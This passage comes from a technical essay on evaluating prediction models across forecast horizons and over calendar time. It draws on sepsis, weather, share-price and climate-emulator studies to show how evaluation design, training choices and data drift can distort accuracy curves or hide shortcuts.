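Yuan and colleagues took 30,000 women who gave birth in 2015 and 30,000 similar women who did not. They trained models on one month of each woman's records, taken three months before the birth or before a matched date. The models did well on new women chosen in the same way, but performance fell sharply when they were given everyone's January records and used to predict who would give birth that year. January records contain little information about a birth in October or later, because the pregnancy has barely begun or has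 not begun at all. The models had learned to rely on signs of mid-pregnancy, so they confidently classed women with these later births as not giving birth. Models trained on January records from the start performed in between. A recurrent neural network did better than logistic regression on the artificial task but worse on the realistic one.

The same thing can happen with sepsis. Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, trained and tested five algorithms on 19,976 Danish hospital admissions, using four ways of choosing when to predict. When they predicted exactly 12 hours before onset, or at a random time for patients without sepsis, the best AUROC was 0.906. Under the three schemes that a hospital could run, such as predicting every six hours, the best AUROCs were between 0.747 and 0.779. The algorithm that scored 0.906, a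 collection of randomised decision trees, came last in the six-hourly test with 0.566.

The fixed-time models also treated high blood oxygen as a sign of coming sepsis, which is medically backwards. Lauritsen and colleagues suspect that the way they chose the prediction times introduced this spurious association.

There is no standard correction for any of this. Fixed-horizon evaluation gave the highest AUROC in the Danish data and the lowest in Berlin.

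### Why longer stays produce higher peaks

Peak-score evaluation is attractive because it resembles an alarm that goes off once a score crosses a threshold. But a patient with more scores has more chances to get a high one by luck.

Imagine a worthless model whose scores are independent random numbers. It scores a septic patient $m$ times before onset and a comparison patient $n$ times. The highest of all these scores is equally likely to be any of them, so the septic patient has the higher peak with probability

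$$\frac{m}{m+n}$$

With 24 scores for the septic patient and 48 for the other, the AUROC is 0.33. With the numbers swapped, it is 0.67. The model has no predictive value in either case, so a fair test would give an AUROC of 0.5. Real scores change slowly from hour to hour, so the effect is weaker in practice, but in the same direction.

In Do and colleagues' data, comparison patients tended to have more hours of scores than septic patients had before onset, so the comparison patients' peak scores were too high. Matching the two groups raised the AUROC.

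The bias can also make a model look better than it is. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the general version of the second Epic model on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. This method gave an AUROC of 0.86. When they instead scored the model hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, and the number of false alarms per true alarm rose from 6 to 24.

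Peak-score bias probably explains only part of that gap. The hourly method compares patients with others who have been in hospital equally long, so it excludes the easy comparison between a seriously ill patient and one who went home after three hours.

### The metric and its uncertainty

AUROC suits a horizon profile because, unlike precision (the share of alarms that turn out to be right), it does not depend directly on how common the outcome is. In continuous evaluation, more hours count as positive at longer horizons. If sepsis follows within 6 hours for 1% of hours and within 24 hours for 3%, an alarm that goes off at random has a precision of 1% at the 6-hour horizon and 3% at the 24-hour horizon. Raw precision would rise even though the alarm is useless at both horizons. Do and colleagues therefore also divided precision by the share of positives at each horizon.

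AUROC has its own limitation, since it doesn't measure how often a model raises alarms. When Do and colleagues set the threshold to catch 80% of positives at the six-hour horizon, patients without sepsis set off an alarm about once every four hours in Boston and once every two hours in Berlin. A hospital would want to know the alarm rate as well as the AUROC.

Each point on the curve also needs an error bar, and with hourly predictions it is easy to make the bar much too narrow. A hundred patients with a hundred scores each provide 10,000 predictions, but if each patient's scores hardly change, those predictions contain about as much information as a hundred independent observations. Treating all 10,000 as independent would make the error bar about ten times too narrow.

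Evaluators usually use the bootstrap to estimate how much an AUROC varies. They draw patients at random from the dataset, with replacement, to make a new sample of the same size, keeping all of each patient's predictions together. They then recalculate the AUROC and repeat the process a thousand times. To test whether accuracy differs between two horizons, they should calculate both AUROCs in every resample and look at the spread of the difference. Do and colleagues used this method for differences between evaluation schemes. Comparing two separate error bars is less reliable because the same patients contribute to both AUROCs, so the errors in the two AUROCs tend to be correlated.

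At some horizons, too few events have occurred to estimate accuracy. Lübberstedt and colleagues had 390 patients in their test set and could not calculate an AUROC for mortality before about day 50 because too few had died.

### Why published results do not add up to a curve

Many papers report only one horizon, and combining their results into a curve can be misleading. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.894 for predictions up to four hours ahead and 0.926 for predictions further ahead. Treating these averages as points on one curve would imply that sepsis is easier to predict further in advance.

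The difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap widely and the researchers had not planned the four-hour dividing line in advance. The studies also covered different patients. In the review's table, six of the eight short-horizon studies took place in intensive care, compared with ten of the 22 longer-horizon ones. Sepsis is hard to predict in intensive care because nearly everyone there is very ill. Dutta and colleagues' model scored 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care, with the same eight-hour horizon and the same definition in both. A difference in setting alone could therefore produce the reversal.

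The studies also differed in the share of patients with sepsis, which ranged from 0.15% to 50%. When a paper reported several models, Lee and colleagues could take the best-performing one. Lauritsen and colleagues found that some earlier sepsis studies gave comparison patients a random onset time, while another used the last recorded moment of the stay. Lee and colleagues estimate that a comparable model in a new setting could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.66 to 0.98, so a gap of 0.03 between horizons means very little.

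### A checklist

A horizon profile is much easier to interpret if the evaluator does the following, in this order:

1. Define the event and the rule that sets its starting time, and keep both the same at every horizon. If there are several accepted definitions, draw a curve for each.
2. State whether each horizon is a single point, a cumulative window or a window after a gap.
3. Choose moments of prediction that someone could identify at the time, such as every hour after admission, and decide whether to include predictions made after treatment began.
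4. Count the patients and events at each horizon. Then redraw the curve using only patients who are eligible at all horizons, to see whether its shape survives.
5. Say what endpoint the comparison patients have, and report results with and without onset matching.
6. Use peak scores only if both groups had similar observation times.
7. Plot AUROC for events, or error and skill for measurements, and give the number of false alarms at a realistic threshold.
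8. Resample whole patients, and test differences between horizons within the same resamples.
9. Extend the curve to a horizon at which the model should fail, and investigate if it doesn't.

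## How training choices shape the curve

Two models trained on the same data with the same inputs can have horizon profiles that cross, even if neither relies on a shortcut. One common reason is a difference in training horizon, which is how far ahead a model has to predict during training. A model trained to predict tomorrow's weather will often do better on tomorrow's weather than a model trained to predict next week's, but worse on next week's.

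A series from the discussion of sound forecasters shows how:

$$Y_t = 0.1\,Y_{t-1} + 0.8\,Y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

Suppose a forecaster uses a rollout with one adjustable number, $a$. The forecast for the next step is $a$ times the current value, so the forecast for two steps ahead is $a^2$ times the current value. The table gives the errors, as a share of the series' variance, for three ways of choosing $a$.

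| Error minimised in training | Best $a$ | Error at one step | Error at two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Average of the two | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Two steps ahead | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.28 |

The curves cross because the model is too simple for the series, so no single value of $a$ suits both horizons. A model that also used the previous value could learn the true rule from one-step training alone.

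### Why long training helps and why it is hard

Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal horizons in forecasting*, studied this trade-off mathematically for models that forecast by rollout. Their training loss is the average squared error over every step of the rollout, up to the training horizon. They compare a model trained up to a short horizon $S$, with parameters $\theta_S$, and a model trained up to a long horizon $L$, with parameters $\theta_L$. Each model does better on its own loss, so the useful comparison is how much each one loses on the other's:

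$$\frac{\text{Loss}_L(\theta_S) - \text{Loss}_L(\theta_L)}{\text{Loss}_S(\theta_L) - \text{Loss}_S(\theta_S)} \sim e^{\lambda(L-S)}$$

The ratio is the short-trained model's disadvantage at long range divided by the long-trained model's disadvantage at short range. In a chaotic system, it grows exponentially with the gap between the training horizons, at a rate equal to the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.4 per day, which is typical of the atmosphere's fastest-growing errors, each five days added to the gap multiplies the ratio by about seven. In a system that repeats the same cycle, the ratio grows only in proportion to the gap. Training at a short horizon can therefore worsen long-range forecasts much more than training at a long horizon worsens short-range ones.

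The proof depends on how a small change to the parameters spreads through a rollout. The change slightly alters the first prediction, and a chaotic system then amplifies that difference at every later step. The long-horizon loss is therefore much more sensitive to the parameters than the short-horizon loss, so moving from $\theta_S$ to $\theta_L$ changes the long-horizon loss much more.

The same sensitivity makes training over long horizons difficult. As the training horizon grows, the slopes of the loss get steeper, but the loss has a ceiling because the system's values stay within limits. Along a straight line between two parameter settings, the loss therefore has to turn up and down more often, and the number of peaks and troughs grows at the same rate as the ratio above. Training follows the slope downhill, so these extra turns make it more likely to get stuck.

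Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues compare only pairs of models in which $\theta_S$ and $\theta_L$ lie in each other's basin of attraction, which means that retraining the long-trained model on the short horizon would turn it into the short-trained one, and vice versa. Without this condition, training on the long horizon can produce a model that is bad at short range. In the example above, the two-step error depends only on $a^2$, so $a = -0.92$ is exactly as good as $a = 0.92$ two steps ahead. One step ahead, $a = -0.92$ does much worse, with an error of 2.77, because it gets the sign wrong. Retraining the one-step solution for two steps would lead to 0.92, but training from a different starting point might lead to $-0.92$.

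The other assumptions are also demanding. The system must be deterministic and fully observable, the data must cover all of its usual states, and the model must already be a good approximation. Simulated weather comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but hospital records don't because they leave out much of what determines a patient's future. With modest noise, the result holds approximately, but only up to some horizon.

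In experiments on four simulated systems, the ratio rose with the gap between the horizons, although the results for one, the Lorenz attractor, were too erratic to show whether the growth was exponential. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues also trained networks at many horizons and tested them at several others. Error fell and then rose as the training horizon grew. The best training horizon was rarely one step and rarely the horizon being tested. On three real or realistic datasets (a detailed climate simulation, sea-surface temperatures and Amazon's share price), the best training horizon was again longer than one step.

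They also found that, in a simulated food web, the best training horizon was longer when the network had more computing time, so two teams with different amounts of computing time could get different curves from the same method. When the model had exactly the same equations as the system and only the parameters were unknown, the best solution was the same at every training horizon. A crossing caused by training horizon is therefore a sign that the models are approximations, as nearly all models in use are.

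### Rollout length in weather models

The *GraphCast* variants that traded accuracy between short and long range shared an architecture and a dataset. The developers first trained a model on single six-hour steps, then lengthened the rollout one step at a time, up to three days, with 1,000 updates at each length. Variants with longer rollouts therefore had slightly more training, though the developers doubt that this mattered much. Part of the gain at long range came from smoother forecasts, but training on longer rollouts still helped after the developers had smoothed each variant's forecasts by the best amount. They suggest using different variants for short, medium and long horizons. If a forecasting centre did this, its published curve would combine results from several models.

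The best rollout length can also depend on the variable. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid* (Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian model with fine detail over the Nordic region that produces ensembles, which are sets of alternative forecasts for the same moment. The researchers lengthened the training rollout from one six-hour step to six steps and scored the ensembles on accuracy and spread. Forecasts of rain and air pressure improved with every added step. Temperature forecasts were best overall after training with five steps, and wind forecasts after three.

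The squared error of the temperature and wind forecasts kept falling with each added training step. But the alternative forecasts in the ensemble sometimes became similar to one another faster than they became accurate, which made the ensemble overconfident and worsened its score. An evaluator who plotted only squared error would have concluded that six steps was best for everything.

The learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each update, can change the shape of the curve even though it has no obvious connection to time. When Nordhagen and colleagues tried three learning rates, the highest tended to give good forecasts at short lead times and worse ones at longer lead times. The effect was clearest for rain.

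Garg and colleagues compared ten weather models and argue that training matters more than architecture. Model rankings changed with lead time, and the three models that ranked highest at most lead times came from three different architecture families. They also cite an experiment in which other researchers changed only GraphCast's loss function and improved the finest detail it could resolve from 1,250 km to 160 km.

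The ten-model comparison is weak evidence for this claim because, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of training. On day five, the models' errors in a standard measure of air pressure aloft ranged from about 24 to 39 metres, although Garg and colleagues describe the errors as tightly clustered. The loss-function experiment and the GraphCast variants are much more informative because they change one thing at a time.

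Architecture can affect the curve too. In *Stabilizing autoregressive forecasts in chaotic systems via multi-rate latent recurrence* (2026), two network designs are about equally accurate at short lead times on simulated chaotic systems, but at longer ones, one drifts from the truth much faster. *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting* (2026) reports that one family of networks has lower error only for the first few rollout steps, after which a different kind of model is more stable.

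### Rollout against direct forecasting

Choosing between a rollout and direct prediction of the distant horizon can also make curves cross. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) compares the two on weather up to six weeks ahead, using the same basic network throughout. One version advances the forecast a week at a time. The other two predict each week directly, one with six separate models, one for each week, and the other with a single model that is told which week to predict. The table shows the correlation between predicted and observed departures from the seasonal normal, averaged over temperature, pressure and rain.

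| Version | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout, trained on single steps only | 0.620 | 0.295 | 0.176 | 0.155 |
| Rollout, then trained on its own six-week rollouts | 0.609 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 0.219 |
| Separate model for each week | 0.620 | 0.299 | 0.208 | 0.187 |
| One direct model, told the week | 0.422 | 0.265 | 0.175 | 0.141 |

The fully trained rollout is slightly worse than the separate models in week 1 and better from week 2 onwards. Dong and Mengaldo had expected direct forecasting to suit these long horizons better, because errors accumulate in a rollout. They suggest that each separate model was held back by training on only one kind of example, while the model that takes the week as an input had to learn six quite different tasks at once. They give one figure per version, so the week 1 gap of 0.011 could be due to chance. The gaps at longer horizons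 are larger and all in the same direction.

Other researchers have found the opposite. *The Power of Architecture* (2025) reports that direct forecasting clearly beats rollout for long forecasts with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It attributes this to errors accumulating during rollout, and to the network having to work with its own imperfect predictions after being trained on true past values.

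The table suggests how both results could be right. When trained only on single steps, the rollout does worse than the separate models from week 2 onwards, as *The Power of Architecture* would suggest. It outperforms them only after training on its own predictions. This extra training may also have helped in other ways, but a comparison between direct forecasting and rollout depends on how the developers trained the rollout.

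It is harder to say how much of a rollout's error comes from accumulation. *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that rollouts had up to 28.8% more error than the same models given the true values at each stage. That difference probably overstates how much error the rollout itself adds, because the true values also contain information that no forecaster could have had at the start.

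The training objective caused another crossing in Dong and Mengaldo's experiments. Their model learns to predict a compressed summary of the coming week's weather, and a separate component turns the summary into temperatures and other quantities. They also trained a version to predict the full weather maps. After both versions had trained on rollouts, the full-map version scored higher in week 1 (0.623 to 0.609) but much lower in week 6 (0.120 to 0.219). Dong and Mengaldo argue that full maps contain a lot of detail that nobody can predict weeks ahead, and that a model that has to reproduce this detail learns less about the slow changes that remain predictable. If so, the full-map version's steeper curve comes from its training objective, and the model may have no spurious input.

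### When the best training horizon is not the one tested

Song, Liu and Chen (2026) found in *The Label Horizon Paradox* that training a direct model on exactly the horizon at which it will be tested can be a mistake when the outcome is very noisy. They trained networks to predict the relative returns of 500 medium-sized Chinese companies' shares. They kept the test horizon fixed and varied the training target minute by minute, training five networks for each choice.

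The best training horizon depended on the task. Training on 30-minute returns worked best for predicting returns over the next 30 minutes. An intermediate horizon worked best for predicting 90-minute returns. For returns from one day's close to the next, the best training target came very early in the next day, and training on the full-day return gave much worse results.

Their explanation is a competition between signal and noise. If a network can detect some information that will move a share's price, the price takes time to reflect it. Meanwhile, unrelated events keep moving the price. Let $\alpha(\delta)$ be the strength of the signal in the price after $\delta$ minutes. In their simplified linear model, the squared correlation with the final target is proportional to

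$$\frac{\alpha(\delta)^2}{\alpha(\delta)^2 + K(\delta + \delta_0)}$$

where $K$ determines how much the noise matters and $\delta_0$ allows for noise that is present from the start. The best training horizon is the one with the lowest ratio of noise to squared signal, $(\delta + \delta_0)/\alpha(\delta)^2$.

Suppose $\delta_0$ is 10 minutes, and the price reflects half of the signal after 10 minutes, 90% after 30 and all of it after 90. The ratios for these three horizons are 80, 49 and 100. The 30-minute return is the best training target of the three, even for predicting the 90-minute return. It contains slightly less signal than the 90-minute return but much less noise.

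Song and colleagues then built a method that chooses the training horizon automatically. For one standard network, it raised the correlation between predictions and next-day returns from 0.085 to 0.103. It also improved the correlation for all ten types of network they tried, in each of three Chinese share indices.

This makes a curve built from separate direct models harder to interpret. Even if a developer trains each model on the horizon it will be tested on, the curve may fall faster than the available signal does, because the long-horizon models learned from noisier targets. Song and colleagues tested only shares, but the same could happen in medicine, where a death six months from now may depend on many things that have not happened yet.

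### Equal accuracy, different strategies

Training can also change a model's strategy without visibly changing its held-out accuracy, as D'Amour and colleagues found with a model that predicts acute kidney injury. The model processes hospital records in six-hour blocks and estimates the risk of injury within the next 48 hours. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

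The 15 trained versions of the model used three types of recurrent network, with five random seeds for each type. On ordinary test data, they scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that summarises precision across alarm thresholds. These scores gave little reason to prefer one version over another.

The researchers then shifted each patient's records in the test data to a different time of day. Next, they also removed all blood tests except a basic panel that includes the one used to diagnose kidney injury. Hospitals usually do routine tests in the morning and order extra ones for patients who need closer monitoring, so the timing and choice of tests reveal something about what the staff think. A model that relied only on the patient's physiology should have been largely unaffected.

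Performance fell and varied more between versions, especially when the researchers made both changes. Of two networks that differed only in their random seed, one was far more sensitive to the changes than the other. The changes pushed many risk scores across the alarm threshold, mostly at different moments for the two networks. All the versions relied on hospital routine to some extent, but chance in training affected how much.

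The test is an imperfect measure of reliance on routine because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests contain some real information about the patient, as D'Amour and colleagues point out. But neither fact explains why two networks with the same design and data reacted so differently. The reliance on time of day was also avoidable, since a version trained without time stamps did just as well on ordinary test data.

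D'Amour and colleagues tested only the 48-hour horizon, so nobody knows whether the 15 versions would have had different horizon profiles. They might have, because cues differ in how long they stay informative. But if the versions can have nearly the same accuracy at 48 hours while relying on different inputs, they could plausibly do so at 24 and 72 hours too.

### Controls to run

Before attributing a difference between two curves to a shortcut, an evaluator should find out how much of it comes from training. That requires at least three controls.

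The bootstrap over patients measures only the random variation from the choice of test cases, because every resample uses the same trained model. To measure the variation from training, the evaluator has to retrain each version with different seeds, preferably five or more, and draw a curve for each run.

The test should measure how much the gap between the curves changes from the shortest horizon to the longest. In the mortality study by Frost and colleagues, the gap between the one-day and temporal-difference versions changed by 0.078. An evaluator could calculate the same change for pairs of networks that differ only in their seed. If changes that large are common among those pairs, seed variation is enough to explain the crossing.

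Both models should have the same training horizons, the same data from the same years and similar computing time. Training each model at several horizons is also useful, because if the crossing moves or disappears when the training horizon changes, training is at least part of the cause.

That still would not rule out a shortcut, because the training horizon can affect which inputs a model uses. A model trained to predict death within a day is more likely to rely on a medical test ordered an hour ago than one trained to predict death within a month. The evaluator should therefore repeat any check that alters the inputs, such as shifting the time of day, on models trained at each horizon.

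**Direct forecasting against rollout.** Where a rollout is possible, the evaluator should train the same network to forecast both directly and by rollout, and the rollout training should include the model's own predictions. If the direct model stays accurate at long range while the rollout does not, the inputs contain a long-range signal that the rollout fails to preserve. If the rollout does better, as it did in Dong and Mengaldo's comparison, the direct model's steep curve partly reflects how it was trained. If both curves fall equally fast across several seeds, accumulated rollout error is an unlikely explanation, and the evaluator should check the target and the inputs next.

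## Separating the horizon from change over calendar time

Forecasts can get worse at longer horizons because the distant future is harder to predict, or because the world has changed since the training data ended. Two clocks run at once. One is the horizon. The other is the model's age, which runs from the end of the training data to the moment of the forecast:

$$\text{target date} = \text{training cutoff} + \text{model's age} + \text{horizon}$$

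A six-month forecast from a model whose training data ended 12 months ago is for a date 18 months after the data ended. So is a one-month forecast from a model whose data ended 17 months ago. A change in the world during those 18 months can ruin both forecasts, even though one has a much shorter horizon.

### Kinds of change

*Drift Happens* (2026) gives the usual definitions, where X is the inputs and Y is the outcome. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. For example, a hospital might see more 80-year-olds while the risk for an 80-year-old stays the same. Label shift is a change in the outcome rate P(Y). Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same inputs imply a different outcome, perhaps because a new drug has halved the death rate.

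Label shift can change a model's precision even if the model works as well as before, as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out. An alarm that catches 80% of deteriorating patients and also goes off for 10% of the others has a precision of 47% if 10% of patients deteriorate, but only 14% if 2% do. AUROC stays the same if the distribution of inputs within each group hasn't changed.

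Hospitals also change what they record. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats this as a separate kind of shift because it changes both the recorded inputs and their relation to the outcome, even when the disease stays the same. For example, if doctors used to order a blood test only for patients who looked ill and then start ordering it for everyone, having had the test is no longer a sign of danger.

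The size of a shift poorly predicts how much accuracy a forecasting model will lose. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) tested forecasting models, without retraining them, on nine combinations of dataset and shift. Accuracy held steady or improved in seven of the nine. On one traffic dataset, the models did worst on weekends, although by the usual measures weekends were the smallest of the three shifts tested there.

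### A change that looks like decay

Suppose a team trains a model on data up to December 2024. Every month from January to November 2025, the team uses it to forecast one to twelve months ahead. The model's average error is 10 at every horizon until January 2026, when something in the world changes and the error doubles to 20.

| Horizon | Target months | Forecasts affected | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
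| 1 month | Feb 2025 – Dec 2025 | 0 of 11 | 10.0 |
| 3 months | Apr 2025 – Feb 2026 | 2 of 11 | 11.8 |
| 6 months | Jul 2025 – May 2026 | 5 of 11 | 14.5 |
| 9 months | Oct 2025 – Aug 2026 | 8 of 11 | 17.3 |
| 12 months | Jan 2026 – Nov 2026 | 11 of 11 | 20.0 |

The change affects every twelve-month forecast and no one-month forecast, so the resulting curve looks just like a gradual loss of accuracy as the horizon lengthens. But a one-month forecast made in January 2026 would have been as bad as a twelve-month one. If the team had run the same test a year earlier, the curve would have been flat.

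Fixing the target dates across horizons, as Patton and Timmermann do, is safer than fixing the forecast dates. In the example above, every horizon already has the same eleven forecast dates, but the problem remains because the target dates differ. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) uses the same forecast dates at every horizon so that a change of sample cannot create a slope. That is probably enough for its forecasts, which extend only 14 days ahead.

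### A grid of cutoffs and horizons

An evaluator can separate the effect of the prediction horizon from change over calendar time by training the same model several times with different data cutoffs, then scoring every version at every horizon on the same target dates.

The grid builds on rolling-origin evaluation. The evaluator picks a forecast date, makes forecasts at all horizons using only the data available by then, moves the date forward and repeats. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) lists the settings to choose: the length of the test period, the longest horizon, the size of each step, and whether the training window grows or keeps a fixed length. Evaluators often retrain the model between forecast dates, so each forecast comes from a fairly recently trained version. For the grid, they also need to keep making forecasts with the old versions.

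The grid below shows the example with December 2026 as the target. It assumes that six months of data from after the change would reduce the error to 12.

| Training data end | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| November 2025 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| June 2026 | 12 | 12 | – |

Each row shows one version of the model across horizons. The error stays flat from left to right, so the length of the horizon is not the problem. Each column shows a single horizon at different training cutoffs. The errors are lower in the bottom row, which shows that the older versions were out of date. One cell is empty because a twelve-month forecast for December 2026 has to be made in December 2025, before the June 2026 data exist.

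A real grid needs many target dates, and its rows can still mislead. Short-horizon forecasts use more recent inputs, so a shift in the inputs between two forecast dates can also make performance vary across a row.

Several studies have built parts of such a grid. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) scored eight versions of an intensive-care model, trained on data of different ages, on one common test set. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared language models trained on text from different years. Text from some years is harder to predict, so the researchers subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year. The remaining loss grew with the distance between the training and test years, and grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text.

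Performance curves can also cross as models age. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023), two flexible methods predicted outcomes for lung and colon cancer better than logistic regression when the training data were less than four years old, but eventually did worse with older data. An evaluator who confused the age of the training data with the prediction horizon could mistake this for a crossing of horizon profiles.

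### Why retraining does not stop the second clock

Even when retrained every month, a model that predicts further ahead learns from older examples. Each training example for a model that directly predicts twelve months ahead pairs inputs from one date with the outcome a year later. On 1 January 2026, the newest complete example therefore starts in January 2025, compared with December 2025 for a one-month model. *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that this gap between the newest example and the forecast date mattered more at longer horizons.

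An evaluator can check how much of a curve's slope comes from the gap by training the short-horizon models only on examples as old as those available to the longest-horizon model. This makes the short-horizon models worse than they need to be, so it is useful only as a diagnostic.

The opposite mistake, which makes long horizons look too good, is to train on outcomes not yet known when the test began. *4Cast Lab* (2026) explains that the last *h* − 1 rows of a direct model's training data can contain such outcomes. The evaluator has to remove these rows. Leaving them in gives the longest-horizon models the most information from the future, which can flatten the curve.

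For language models that forecast news events, much of the grid may be impossible to fill. A fair test needs questions that were settled after the model's training cutoff, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that the time between the cutoff and the present has been shrinking. That leaves mostly short horizons to test.

### Air pollution: the largest effect at one day

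Using a rolling test instead of a fixed one can change which model looks best. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* compared three methods in Elche: persistence, SARIMA (a classical statistical model with a seasonal cycle) and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees). When the researchers trained XGBoost on 2017–2022 and tested it on 2023, its skill against persistence was between 0.23 and 0.30 at every horizon from one to seven days. When they retrained it monthly and tested it over 2020–2023, its skill at one day was −0.19, and SARIMA beat it at every horizon.

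But the two tests covered different years, so the difference in years could explain the reversal. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* avoids this problem by scoring both kinds of test on the same days, at 425 European and 365 American stations. At 35% of the European stations and 32% of the American ones, the best model still changed between the two tests at most horizons. On a scale from 0 (identical rankings) to 2 (complete reversal), the disagreement between the two rankings in Europe was 0.91 at one day and about 0.59 at seven.

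Most people would expect the reverse, since long-range forecasts seem more fragile. Old training data explain little of the disagreement. In the fixed test, training ended a median of 637 days before the test period in Europe, but closing that gap reduced the average disagreement only from 0.80 to 0.77. A more likely explanation is that the models are almost tied at one day, when persistence is hard to beat, so small changes can reorder them. The rankings disagreed more at stations where the models were closer in accuracy, but the researchers did not test whether this explains the one-day result.

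The choice of test days also matters. Moving the retraining dates by two weeks produced a disagreement of 0.23 when the scored days stayed the same. In an earlier version of this check, the scored days changed too, and the disagreement was 0.72, nearly as large as the effect of switching between the fixed and rolling tests.

The original result from Elche now looks weak. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a more complete record from the same station, XGBoost's one-day skill under rolling evaluation was +0.13, and none of the one-day differences between the three methods was statistically significant.

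### Share prices: different pasts for different horizons

The horizon can also affect which past data are most useful. In *Which Past Matters?*, Chalvatzis (2026) trained one network design on twelve selections of past data to predict the relative returns of up to 1,000 American shares. He retrained each version monthly for tests from January 2025 to October 2026. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns, multiplied by 100, for the versions that did best at 5, 30 and 120 minutes.

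| Training history | 5 min | 30 min | 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, favouring recent ones | 1.90 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| 24 months, favouring recent ones | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| 12 months, drawn evenly from a two-year period | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The curves cross although the network and its inputs are the same. But the correlations are tiny, and Chalvatzis used one random seed and chose the best versions after seeing the results. The 24-month version also had a different validation procedure. At five minutes, the 6-month version's advantage over one trained on the latest six consecutive months was 0.58, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 1.23.

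The shape of the profile also changed over time. Chalvatzis averaged the predictions of all twelve versions. In the first half of 2025, this average scored 3.72 at five minutes and 1.20 at two hours. In the second half, it scored 0.28 at five minutes, rose to 1.44 at ten, and fell to 0.35 at two hours. Target dates cannot explain this, because no forecast was for more than two hours ahead. Whatever changed affected some horizons much more than others, so the profile from the first half of the year would have poorly predicted the profile from the second.

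### A wind cycle that lasted until the training data ended

Climate modelling provides the clearest example of a calendar test exposing a spurious strategy. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI emulators, which learn from weather records to simulate the atmosphere over decades. The shared protocol used 1979–2014 for training and 2015–2024 for testing. The emulators received the observed sea temperatures and sea ice throughout.

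High above the equator, the winds switch between easterly and westerly in a cycle of a little over two years. Only one emulator, cBottle-1-3, reproduced this cycle. The correlation between its winds and the real ones was 0.98 from 1980 to 2014 and −0.1 from 2015 to 2024.

The emulator, cBottle-1-3, generates each sample independently from the month's sea temperatures and the date, so it cannot carry a cycle forward from one sample to the next. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it had learned to retrieve the winds of the training years from their sea-temperature patterns. A horizon profile could not have revealed this, because the emulator does not forecast from a starting state and its performance can be tracked only over calendar time.

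The emulator's land temperatures also got worse after 2014, but differently. They averaged 0.85°C too cold in the test years, yet with the trend removed, their year-to-year correlation with the real temperatures rose from 0.78 to 0.87. Sea temperatures largely determine land temperatures, so the emulator had learned a relation between the two that still held. Its error was in the average level, which is much easier to correct than a missing mechanism.

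### When a shift exposes a shortcut

A shift exposes a shortcut if it breaks the link between the cue and the outcome but leaves the process of interest unchanged. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's searches, had partly learned to detect winter. It missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

A sound model can also fail when the process changes or when people record it differently. By 1988, the American cancer registry had adopted a new way of coding how far a tumour had spread. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, lung-cancer models trained only on records from after the switch later had a large drop in AUROC, probably because they relied on fields that the registry eventually replaced. Models trained on the whole history avoided the drop. The spread of a tumour is a good predictor of survival, so this failure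 is not evidence that the models had learned a shortcut.

Testing a model on later years can miss a shortcut if the relationship it relies on still holds in those years. Baxter and colleagues also tested ACE2-ERA5, an emulator that takes the level of carbon dioxide as an input. When they held carbon dioxide at its average, the emulator's warming over land disappeared. Physics-based models given fixed carbon dioxide and the observed sea temperatures still produced about two thirds of their usual warming. Because carbon dioxide and sea temperatures have risen together for decades, testing the emulator on a few more recent years would probably not have separated their effects or revealed the shortcut.

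If a model gets worse after a known change and an evaluator suspects a particular input, they can train a second version without that input on the same old data, then test both versions on data from before and after the change. If the full model did better than the second version before the change but worse after it, it was probably relying on a shortcut. If both versions get worse by a similar amount, the process itself may have changed, or they may share another shortcut. Retraining on new data cannot be used to distinguish these cases, because it can fix either failure.

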